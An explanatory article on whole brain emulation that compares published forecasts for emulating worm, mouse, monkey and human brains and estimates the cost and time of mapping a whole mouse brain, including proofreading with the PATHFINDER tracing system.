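# Timelines for whole brain emulation: why forecasts for mouse and primate brains are so uncertain

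## What is a whole brain emulation, and what does it take to make one?

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model that reproduces a brain's behavior by reproducing how the brain's parts interact. Nobody has yet built an accurate one for any animal. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out a technical roadmap in 2008, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on the goal. Neuroscientists want such a model so they can run experiments that would be impossible on a living brain, and clinicians would like to use one to test treatments quickly.

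Published forecasts for emulating mouse, monkey and human brains differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about biology, machines and money, and partly because "emulating a mouse brain" can mean several achievements of very different difficulty. A forecast date makes sense only once it is clear which achievement the forecaster means.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Brains do most of their signalling with neurons, cells that collect electrical signals on branching fibres called dendrites and send their own signal down a long fibre called the axon. The outgoing signal is a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond. Where an axon meets another neuron, the two usually form a synapse, a junction where an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that raises or lowers the second neuron's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and experience can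 strengthen, weaken, create or remove them. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, spread more widely and change how readily whole populations of neurons produce spikes.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. It does not directly show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes, although the size of a synapse and the shape of a cell give clues.

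To run any of this on a computer, a modeller has to decide how much of the cell to keep. The cheap choice is a point neuron, which has no shape at all. In one common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the whole cell is a single voltage *V* that obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R I$$

Here *I* is the current coming in from the synapses, *R* is the cell's electrical resistance, and *τ* sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting level. When *V* reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike, resets *V* and sends the spike to every downstream neuron. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into several sections, each with its own voltage. Two inputs that land on the same dendrite can then reinforce each other before they reach the cell body, which a point neuron leaves out. Each extra section of each cell adds at least one equation.

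### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as a system, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An emulation does this by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

Their illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistics of the text and can write new entries with the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The model differs because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain. Many different brains could have produced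 the same pages, and no amount of training on them can identify the right one. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they copy some human behaviour with a different architecture.

Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail chosen. A network of point neurons reproduces causes at the level of cells and spikes, but it only approximates the activity of the ion channels inside each cell. It can therefore be an emulation at the level of cells and a simulation at the level of ion channels, so calling it an emulation means little unless its builder names the level. Which level is detailed enough to get an animal's behaviour right is an open empirical question.

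### The minimum, and what counts as "whole"

To set a floor, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must contain before they will class it as an emulation at all. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, give five requirements:

- the model covers roughly all of the brain's neurons
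- its wiring follows an accurate connectome, down to single synapses
- it distinguishes different types of cell
- its neurons are point neurons or something more detailed
- it runs at the timescale of spikes

Plasticity and neuromodulators are not on the list, so a model could meet the minimum and be unable to learn anything. It may also be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers measure by comparing the model's predictions with the animal. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sets a much higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body for the brain to control. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the field and still give very different dates if one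 uses the minimum and the other uses Schons's standard.

The definition also has to specify how much of a brain counts as "whole". The edition of the report with a preface dated September 2025 sets the minimum at 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. The newer rule, on the website, is 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Schons describes a 2024 model of the fruit fly brain, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with a little over 127,000 neurons. The full map of a fly brain has 139,000, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. The model therefore includes about 91 percent of the neurons, which is enough for the older rule but not for the newer one.

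The volume condition matters more in mammals because their neurons are so unevenly spread. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but only about a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex has 16 billion neurons and 82 percent of the mass. A model could therefore leave out half of the human cortex, some 8 billion neurons, and still contain just over 90 percent of the brain's neurons, but it would fail the volume condition by a wide margin.

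### From a living brain to a running model

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model from both. Recording has to come before mapping because mapping destroys the brain.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect individual spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. Calcium imaging, in which researchers film neurons that glow when active, reaches about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Researchers can also use optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch cells on or off and watch how the rest of the network reacts. This can reveal whether one neuron influences another, which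 is hard to tell from recordings alone because two neurons that fire together may both be following a third. Coverage is incomplete even in the easiest animals. The best recordings reach about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

These recordings provide the firing rates, timing and synaptic properties that modellers need to set the model's parameters. They also provide a benchmark for checking the finished model.

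Mapping begins after death, when technicians preserve the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope that can show single synapses. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, which specifies the network the modeller has to build. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors, ion channels and transmitters that determine how strong a synapse is or how excitable a cell is. Expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, can keep labels on those molecules. As of October 2025, Schons knew of no connectome with such molecular labels.

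The modeller then builds a network with the mapped wiring, gives its neurons and synapses starting values, and adjusts those values until the model's activity matches part of the recordings. The modeller tests the model against the remaining recordings. Another test, called embodiment, is to connect the network to a simulated or robotic body, feed it sights or smells, and compare its movements with the real animal's. A mismatch means that something is missing from the data or wrong with the model, and gives experimenters a reason to take a particular new measurement.

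A laboratory could in principle carry out the whole sequence on a single fly or small fish, but probably not on a single mammal. Fixed tissue can be imaged over many years, whereas neural activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose structure-to-function inference instead. Researchers would study small animals, in which they can measure both structure and activity, to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, wiring and molecules. They would then apply those methods to a mammal's connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge. If they are right about the limits on recording, every date for a mouse, monkey or human emulation assumes that somebody will solve it.

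### How the brains compare in size

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Relative to the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 1/230,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 1/700 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1/500 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 |
| Marmoset | 640 million | 9 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 90 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 |

The first three counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mammals' counts come from Herculano-Houzel (2011), *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory grinds brain regions into a uniform suspension and counts the cells in samples of it. The macaque figure is for the rhesus macaque. The crab-eating macaque, also a common laboratory animal, has a little over half as many neurons.

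Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel could find no original count behind that number, and noted that some published estimates for the cortex and the cerebellum would together exceed 120 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) questioned whether anyone knows the number, and *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defended the count of 86 billion against criticism of its small samples and its method. The dispute matters very little for forecasting, because even a 40 percent error is small compared with the thirteenfold increase from macaque to human.

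Scanning difficulty also increases faster than neuron count, because a microscope has to image the brain's whole volume. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but its brain is more than 10,000 times as large. From mouse to macaque, the number of neurons increases 90-fold and brain mass increases 210-fold. From macaque to human, the increases are closer, at 13-fold and 17-fold, because primate brains get larger across species mostly by adding neurons of about the same size.

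### Four targets under one name

The most concrete thing a forecaster might be predicting is a connectome, a map of the wiring of an animal's nervous system. News of a finished map can be mistaken for news of a digital animal, which may still be far off. For example, researchers published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and Schons acknowledges the complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm.

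Researchers have already come close to running a simulation the size of the human brain, but this is different from emulating a brain. Schons describes a basic human-scale model that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. Its wiring cannot have been copied from any person's brain, because the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, out of a million or more. Such a run tests whether computers can handle a simulation of this size, but provides very little evidence about whether the model thinks or behaves like a human.

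A generic emulation would work like a typical member of its species. Its builders could combine activity data from some mice, wiring from another and molecular measurements from others. It should behave like a mouse and, if it includes plasticity, learn like one, but it would have no particular mouse's past. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes "scanning" from "functionalization". Scanning is reading out the state of one particular brain, meaning which neurons connect, through which synapses and how strongly. Functionalization is knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. An emulation needs both, but a generic one can probably tolerate many errors in the scan, as long as the network still works the way a mouse's does.

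An emulation of one individual has much less room for error than a generic one. The scan must be of that individual, and it must be fine enough to preserve whatever physical traces hold the memories. The laboratory also gets only one attempt, because it can't record more activity from the brain after slicing it. "Uploading" a person refers only to this kind of emulation. Schons thinks that an exceptionally accurate model could in theory include an organism's memories and personality, but calls the accuracy this would take "absolutely unclear". In mice, researchers could at least test for memories directly by training an animal in a maze, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation can find the way out without having to learn the maze from scratch, as a generic emulation would.

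## Which dates have been forecast, and how was each one reached?

Most of the dates below come from four sources. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) extends trends in computing and brain measurement to estimate when they would suffice for a whole mammalian brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, lays out a roadmap with budgets. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the dates neuroscientists gave when asked. *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is an open question on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts.

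| Source | Date made | Target | Method | Date forecast | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igarashi | June 2025 | Mouse, cellular-level simulation | Trend extrapolation | Around 2034 | Single date |
| Igarashi | June 2025 | Marmoset, cellular-level simulation | Trend extrapolation | Around 2044 | Single date |
| Igarashi | June 2025 | Human, cellular-level simulation | Trend extrapolation | Later than 2044 | Open-ended |
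| Schons | 2026 | Fruit fly or zebrafish, emulation | Interviews and trends | 2029 to 2034 | Three to eight years |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse, generic emulation | Roadmap with budget | 2030s | Up to 10 years later |
| Schons | 2026 | Human, generic emulation | Roadmap with budget | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Aug–Oct 2024 | Worm, emulation | Survey | 2045 | 2035 to 2055 |
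| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Aug–Oct 2024 | Mouse, emulation | Survey | 2065 | 2045 to 2095 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Aug–Oct 2024 | Human, emulation | Survey | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Human, full emulation | Pooled volunteer forecasts | November 2073 | January 2042 to 2207 |

The ranges in the last column differ in meaning. In the survey, they run from the year by which the typical respondent was 10 percent confident to the year by which that respondent was 90 percent confident. Metaculus usually displays the middle 50 percent of the probability in its combined forecast. Schons gives the extra years the work might take, without a probability. Of the four, only Igarashi gives a date for a monkey.

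Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* reports that the company Eon Systems expects to simulate an entire mouse connectome within two years. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all.

### Extending the trends

Igarashi examined four trends: supercomputer power, the sorting of neurons into types, connectomics, and the recording of activity from many neurons at once. From these, Igarashi estimated that a mouse simulation "could be realized" around 2034 and a simulation of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. For humans, Igarashi gave only a lower limit, "likely later than 2044".

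Trend extrapolation generally works like this. A forecaster measures how quickly some capability has been growing, estimates how far it still falls short of what the project needs, and calculates how long the growth would take to close the gap. If the capability doubles every *d* years and has to increase by a factor of *F*, the wait is

$$t = d \log_2 F$$

A thousandfold shortfall takes about 10 years to close if the capability doubles every year, and about 20 if it doubles every two years. A project that needs several capabilities has to wait for the last one to be ready, so the forecast date depends on which ones the forecaster includes. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, criticized most emulation forecasts for considering only a fraction of the technologies involved, when the bottleneck may be among the rest. This criticism applies less to Igarashi's list, which covers biological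 data as well as computers, than to a forecast based on computing alone. But the list has no trend for measuring plasticity or for predicting a neuron's behavior from its structure.

Igarashi's target is also a simulation, so a program could meet it in 2034 and still not behave like a mouse. The date when something becomes possible is earlier than the date when somebody will probably have done it, unless the money and staff are already available.

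Computing seems to have progressed well since the forecast. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A whole mouse brain has about eight times as many neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the cortex model, told GeekWire that much better models would need "much more data than currently available".

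In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a simulation far larger than a mouse brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation had about as many model neurons as a human brain has neurons, almost two decades before Igarashi's earliest date for a human simulation. But Igarashi attributed the lack of a human simulation in 2024 to missing brain measurements as well as slow computers, and Feng and colleagues had no new measurements of the kind a connectome provides.

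Feng and colleagues started from MRI scans, dividing the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. Each block of cortex represents roughly 870,000 neurons. A second kind of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability that a neuron in one block connects to neurons in another. The program then drew the individual synapses at random, along with their strengths and delays. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models. Its synapses never change, because the researchers thought there was too little evidence to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain.

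One of their methods for saving memory would not work for an emulation. Instead of storing its synapses, the program could regenerate the same ones from a random seed whenever a neuron fired. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. The method worked because the wiring was random. A measured connectome has to be stored synapse by synapse, so an emulation with the same number of neurons and synapses could need much more memory.

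Supercomputers may therefore be ready before the other items on Igarashi's list. The 2034 date for the mouse now depends mainly on how quickly researchers can collect data on the wiring, cell types and activity of real mouse brains.

### A roadmap with budgets

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate and well-tested emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish brain in three to eight years, which from 2026 means between 2029 and 2034. He expects this to cost around $100 million, mainly to turn scattered laboratory work into a production line that records and scans many whole brains. He bases the dates on dozens of conversations with experts and on "guesses informed by technological trendlines".

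The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives the same three to eight years for the fly and fish and says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. The article is about the report that Schons led and Arkhipov co-wrote, so it shouldn't be counted as a second forecast.

If the small-brain stage succeeds, Schons puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, at tens of billions. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. He says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for humans. Those delays would move the mouse emulation to the 2040s and the human one to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

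The error bars extend only towards later dates and higher costs, so "late 2040s" is close to the early end of what Schons considers plausible, rather than his central estimate. He gives no probabilities, so it is unclear whether he thinks a human emulation is likely by the 2090s or merely possible.

Schons's mouse forecast depends on a fly or fish brain being emulated first, and Schons doesn't give a probability for either step. If, for example, the fly or fish had a 60 percent chance of being done by 2034, and the mouse then had a 50 percent chance of following by the end of the 2030s, the chance of both would be 30 percent. If the small brain took the full eight years, about five years would be left to finish the mouse on time.

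Schons's budgets assume that software will take over nearly all proofreading. In that case, he expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars, which leaves room for other work within the billion. For a human he multiplies by about 1,000 and gets roughly $100 billion for the first connectome, at current prices for microscopes and storage. That is more than the "tens of billions" he allows for the entire human emulation. The figures are consistent only if equipment becomes several times cheaper before anybody starts on a human brain. This could well happen over twenty years, but it means his forecast also depends on falling equipment prices.

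In his 2025 guide, Schons wrote that reliable recording of every neuron in a mouse might not happen until late this century, if ever. The forecast date for a mouse emulation therefore depends on inferring neurons' function from their structure, an approach he calls speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". The fly and mouse projects would use different methods for this step, so no established trend connects them.

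According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to map the mouse brain. The article cites research from late 2025, so the map would be finished in the second half of the 2030s at the earliest, and perhaps not until the early 2040s. Modellers can begin before the map is complete, but they would have little time before 2040 to fit and test a whole-brain model.

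Schons's forecast already allows for some help from AI. He expects AI to speed up parts of the work greatly, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps, many of which involve handling physical tissue.

It is unclear what kind of emulation these dates refer to. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic and says any viable emulation must include plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* broadly accepts his dates but assumes the endpoint is a brain with frozen synapses. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form memories. If the dates are for that kind of model, an emulation that can learn would presumably come later.

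### Asking neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. The smaller group consisted mainly of people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Of the 273 with working email addresses, 33 responded (12.1 percent). For the larger group, they collected addresses from the 2022 to 2024 abstract booklets of the Computational and Systems Neuroscience conference (COSYNE). Of the 3,830 people they reached, 279 responded (7.3 percent). Almost nine in ten of the 312 respondents therefore came from COSYNE, which attracts people used to thinking about brains in terms of computation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest repeating the survey with attendees of broader neuroscience meetings.

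With response rates this low, people who already find emulation exciting may be overrepresented among the respondents. This is less likely because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The researchers also offered gift cards for completed surveys, worth $75 for the engram group and $20 for the conference group. When they first invited a tenth of the conference list without offering payment, far fewer people replied, which suggests that many of the eventual respondents would not have taken part out of interest alone.

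Only 230 of the 312 people finished the survey, and the questions about emulation dates came in the fifth of its six sections. The forecast dates could be based on few more than 230 answers.

The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies the original's internal causal structure closely enough that its responses would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". This is much harder than emulating a generic mouse, because the emulation has to match one particular animal. Respondents who took the wording literally would have expected the emulated mouse to remember a maze that the living mouse had learned. The definition doesn't include a test or specify how long the emulation has to remain indistinguishable.

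For the worm *C. elegans*, the mouse and the human, each respondent gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that at least one emulation would have existed. The median answers were 2035, 2045 and 2055 for the worm, 2045, 2065 and 2095 for the mouse, and 2075, 2125 and 2200 for the human.

These look like more precise dates than they are, because respondents could not enter a year of their own. They had to choose the closest option from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Each median therefore stands for a range of possible dates, and the ranges get wider later in the list. If people rounded as instructed, the medians mean roughly this:

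| Median answer | Dates that round to it |
|---|---|
| Worm, 50 percent: 2045 | 2040 to 2050 |
| Mouse, 50 percent: 2065 | 2060 to 2070 |
| Mouse, 90 percent: 2095 | 2090 to 2110 |
| Human, 10 percent: 2075 | 2070 to 2080 |
| Human, 50 percent: 2125 | 2110 to 2137 |
| Human, 90 percent: 2200 | 2175 or any later year |

The last row is the worst affected. Someone who was 90 percent confident of human emulation by 2400, but not by any earlier date, had to choose between 2200 and "Never". The value of 2200 should therefore be read as a lower limit. The list may also have influenced people's answers, since eight of its eleven years fall before 2100.

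The range from 2075 to 2200 describes how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how widely neuroscientists disagreed. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues took the median answer to each of three questions, and those medians could be the same even if a quarter of the sample expected human emulation by 2060 and another quarter thought it would never happen.

Only 10.3 percent of respondents put the chance of human emulation ever being achieved below 10 percent. If the medians count "Never" as the latest possible answer, at least half of the respondents were 90 percent confident that it would happen eventually. Yet respondents gave a median probability of 62 percent that an emulation could, even in theory, reproduce an animal's memory behaviour, given a full structural map and recordings from its cells. These answers are consistent only if the sample split almost exactly in half, or if some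 respondents had a looser idea of emulation in mind when they gave their dates. I would not put much weight on either explanation without the individual responses, but several respondents commented that the meaning of "emulation" was ambiguous.

### Forecasts from Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast as often as they like. Its question about a full human emulation opened in 2019, and 173 people had answered it by October 2025. Their combined median was November 2073. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) shows the range for the 2019 question as January 2042 to 2207. If the site's usual convention applies, the forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 2042 and a quarter after 2207.

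Metaculus forecasters give a 50 percent chance by about the same date that the typical surveyed neuroscientist gives a 10 percent chance.

Forecasts for the worm depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) counts the worm as uploaded if top computational neuroscientists are satisfied that it has been. In October 2025 it stood at 33 percent, with 115 forecasters. An earlier version, Metaculus' *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020), stood at 30 percent in December 2024, with 112 forecasters. Only three more people had joined in ten months, so the forecast may have changed little because opinion was stable or because few people were paying attention.

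A related question asks when a digital model of the worm's nervous system will reproduce its full range of behaviour with at least 90 percent accuracy. The median forecast from ten people was 2059, with a range from 2044 to beyond 2075, the last year the question allows. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) shows the same question with a median of 2063, also from ten forecasters. With so few forecasters, one or two people changing their minds can move the median by years.

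In October 2025, 27 forecasters gave a 58 percent chance that an exascale connectome would be public by June 2031. "Exascale" presumably means an exabyte of data, or 1,000 petabytes. Schons cites an estimate of about 500 petabytes for images of a whole mouse brain. The forecasters therefore seem more hopeful about mapping than the researchers who expect the mouse to take another 10 to 15 years, although a data set could be that large without being a complete, corrected map of one brain.

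Metaculus also has questions that link emulation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. On *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), 76 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent in November 2025. On the older question of whether emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence, 434 forecasters also said 1 percent.

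These answers are hard to reconcile with a one-in-four chance of human emulation by January 2042. If emulation almost never arrives within five years of AGI, emulation by that date requires AGI by about 2037, so the forecasters would need to give AGI by then at least a 24 percent chance, which they may well do. They may also regard a generic human emulation as something less than an uploaded mind, and different groups of people answered the questions.

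*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human emulation would take at least about a year after AGI, even with enormous spending and superintelligent help. This is consistent with the Metaculus forecasters' 1 percent, because the essay estimates how quickly the work could go if somebody made it a priority, while the forecasters also have to consider whether anybody would.

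### How much of the disagreement is about the target?

The mouse forecasts span about 30 years, from Igarashi's 2034 to the survey's 2065. Part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of date. Igarashi estimated when a simulation would become feasible, and Schons gave an optimistic date for an emulation. The fairest comparison from the survey is probably 2045, the year by which the typical respondent was 10 percent confident of an emulation. That reduces the gap to between about 5 and 15 years, which could easily be explained by the difference between a generic mouse and a copy that is indistinguishable from one particular mouse.

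For humans, the same adjustment leaves a larger gap, with Schons's late 2040s still more than 25 years before the survey's 10 percent year of 2075. But his error bars extend the date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, which overlaps with the period in which the typical respondent's confidence rises from 10 to 50 percent. Schons is also forecasting an easier target, so he and the median neuroscientist may disagree much less than "2040s" and "2125" suggest.

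The two worm questions on Metaculus suggest how much a forecast can depend on the definition of success. One definition has a 33 percent chance of being met before 2030, while the median forecast for the other is around 2060. This is weak evidence, because the second number comes from ten people. Still, if forecasts for two definitions can be decades apart for an animal with 300 neurons, they could be at least as far apart for a mouse.

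Forecasts for human emulation differ even when their targets match. The Metaculus question and the survey were both about a full human emulation, but their medians are about 50 years apart. The survey's definition may be somewhat stricter, but it would have to be much stricter to explain the gap. On Metaculus, 173 people answered the same question, and the middle half of their combined forecast covers 165 years.

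Experts can also give very different dates for the same goal. In *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), Rahnev wrote that he would be "shocked" if mind uploading worked within the next 100 years, though he thought it might happen in 200. He therefore saw very little chance of success before 2125, the year by which the median respondent in the survey gave even odds. Both forecasts were about copying a particular brain, so most of this difference must come from different views of how hard the problem is.

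For the mouse, the choice of target and the kind of date could explain most of the gap between the published forecasts. For humans, a gap of about 50 years remains. Part of it may also reflect different targets, because a one-sentence definition leaves much unspecified. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Some researchers think data on how the brain functions would suffice, while others insist on biophysical accuracy.

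## How soon could a whole mouse brain be mapped?

The largest published map of mouse brain wiring that shows individual synapses covers about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large.

The map came from MICrONS, a programme run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes how the MICrONS Consortium filmed about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse as it watched videos, then reconstructed the same tissue with electron microscopes. The block of tissue contains more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and 523 million synapses. More than 100 scientists worked on the map, according to The New York Times (2025), but they have proofread only some of the neurons, and the reconstructions of the rest still contain the tracing software's mistakes.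 Many axons also run out of the block, so the map can't show where they end.

### Preserving, slicing and imaging

The early steps depend mostly on chemistry and physics. Technicians have to preserve the brain and, for electron microscopy, soak it in heavy metals that make cell membranes visible. The chemicals spread by diffusion, which takes about 100 times as long to cover ten times the distance, so a method that works on a small block can fail in the middle of a whole brain. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock, Callaway and colleagues, 2020) listed staining among the main hurdles for a whole mouse brain, along with slicing the tissue without losses and imaging it fast enough.

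Lab Manager reports that Allen Institute researchers cut the MICrONS block into more than 25,000 slices, so each slice was about 40 nanometres thick. A mouse brain is roughly a centimetre long, so it would yield about 250,000 slices of that thickness, each with a much larger area. The thinnest axons are not much wider than the thickness of a slice. If several slices in a row are damaged or missing, it may be impossible to match the axons on one side of the gap with those on the other.

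The imaging work depends on the size of the voxels, the three-dimensional pixels that make up the scan. A brain of volume *V*, imaged with cubic voxels of width *s*, needs

$$N = \frac{V}{s^3}$$

voxels. For 500 cubic millimetres and 10-nanometre voxels, that is 5 × 10¹⁷. To finish in five years, the microscopes would have to collect 3.2 billion voxels a second, day and night. Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains*, reports that this would take about 20 electron microscopes, each costing several million dollars. Microscopes can work in parallel, so this step can be shortened with money: 40 machines would take two and a half years.

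At one byte per voxel, the images would fill 500 petabytes, which matches the estimate Schons cites. This scan is only a projection, although some secondary accounts describe it as already done. *The Mind of a Mouse* gives a figure twice as high, 1 exabyte. Resolution could explain the difference, because using voxels 8 nanometres wide instead of 10 would almost double the total. Multiplying the 1.6 petabytes that MICrONS collected by 500 gives 800 petabytes, which is between the two. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the requirement at voxels of a few tens of nanometres or less. At 20 nanometres, images of the same brain would fill only about 63 petabytes, although thin axons would be harder to follow.

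*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Payne, who founded E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, proposes compressing the images as they come off the microscope. If compression discards detail, a laboratory might be unable to trace the brain again later with better software.

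### Why proofreading costs so much

Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. In a split error, it breaks one neuron into several pieces. In a merge error, it joins two neurons, so the map shows each of them with the other's connections. The software examines one small region at a time, but an axon can cross thousands of them. Ding and Zhao (2026) point out in *SkNeXt enables topology-guided neuronal reconstruction from petabyte-scale microscopy data* that predictions that are accurate in each region can still produce an incorrect neuron when combined.

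Measured error rates show how quickly this happens. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, makes about 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon in mouse cortex, according to Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*. If errors occur independently at a rate *r*, the chance that the software traces an axon of length *L* without any is

$$P = e^{-rL}$$

For an axon with 10 millimetres of branches, the average is about eight errors, and the chance of none is about 1 in 2,700. To get 90 percent of such axons right without human help, the error rate would have to fall about 75-fold.

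People have to fix the remaining errors. Proofreading the complete fruit fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Schons, the report estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

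The proofreading estimate comes to $100 to $300 per neuron for 70 million neurons. Schons also gives a much higher cost for rodents, about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone, which would come to $70 billion for the whole brain. The estimate of 100,000 person-years allows only about three hours per mouse neuron, but Schons says that one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

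The estimates may describe different neurons. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small granule cells. A large cortical neuron with a long axon might take 40 hours to proofread, but the average neuron in the brain may not take that long. If the average were 40 hours, proofreading the whole brain would take about 1.3 million person-years.

### What PATHFINDER changes

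PATHFINDER tries different ways of joining small fragments of neurons. A neural network trained on proofread neurons then checks whether each joined shape looks like a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. In a test on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software.

Schons writes that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 500 billion cubic microns, so

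$$\frac{5 \times 10^{11}}{67{,}200} \approx 7.4 \text{ million hours}$$

The 7.4 million hours are almost certainly human labour rather than computer time, which would be easier to supply because Google could run thousands of machines at once. Rieger and colleagues, who include PATHFINDER's developers, divide an earlier estimate of 300,000 person-years by 84 to get about 3,570 person-years of remaining labour for a mouse brain. That nearly matches 7.4 million hours, which is 3,580 person-years at 40 hours a week. The 67,200 cubic microns are therefore the amount of tissue a person can correct in an hour after PATHFINDER has traced it.

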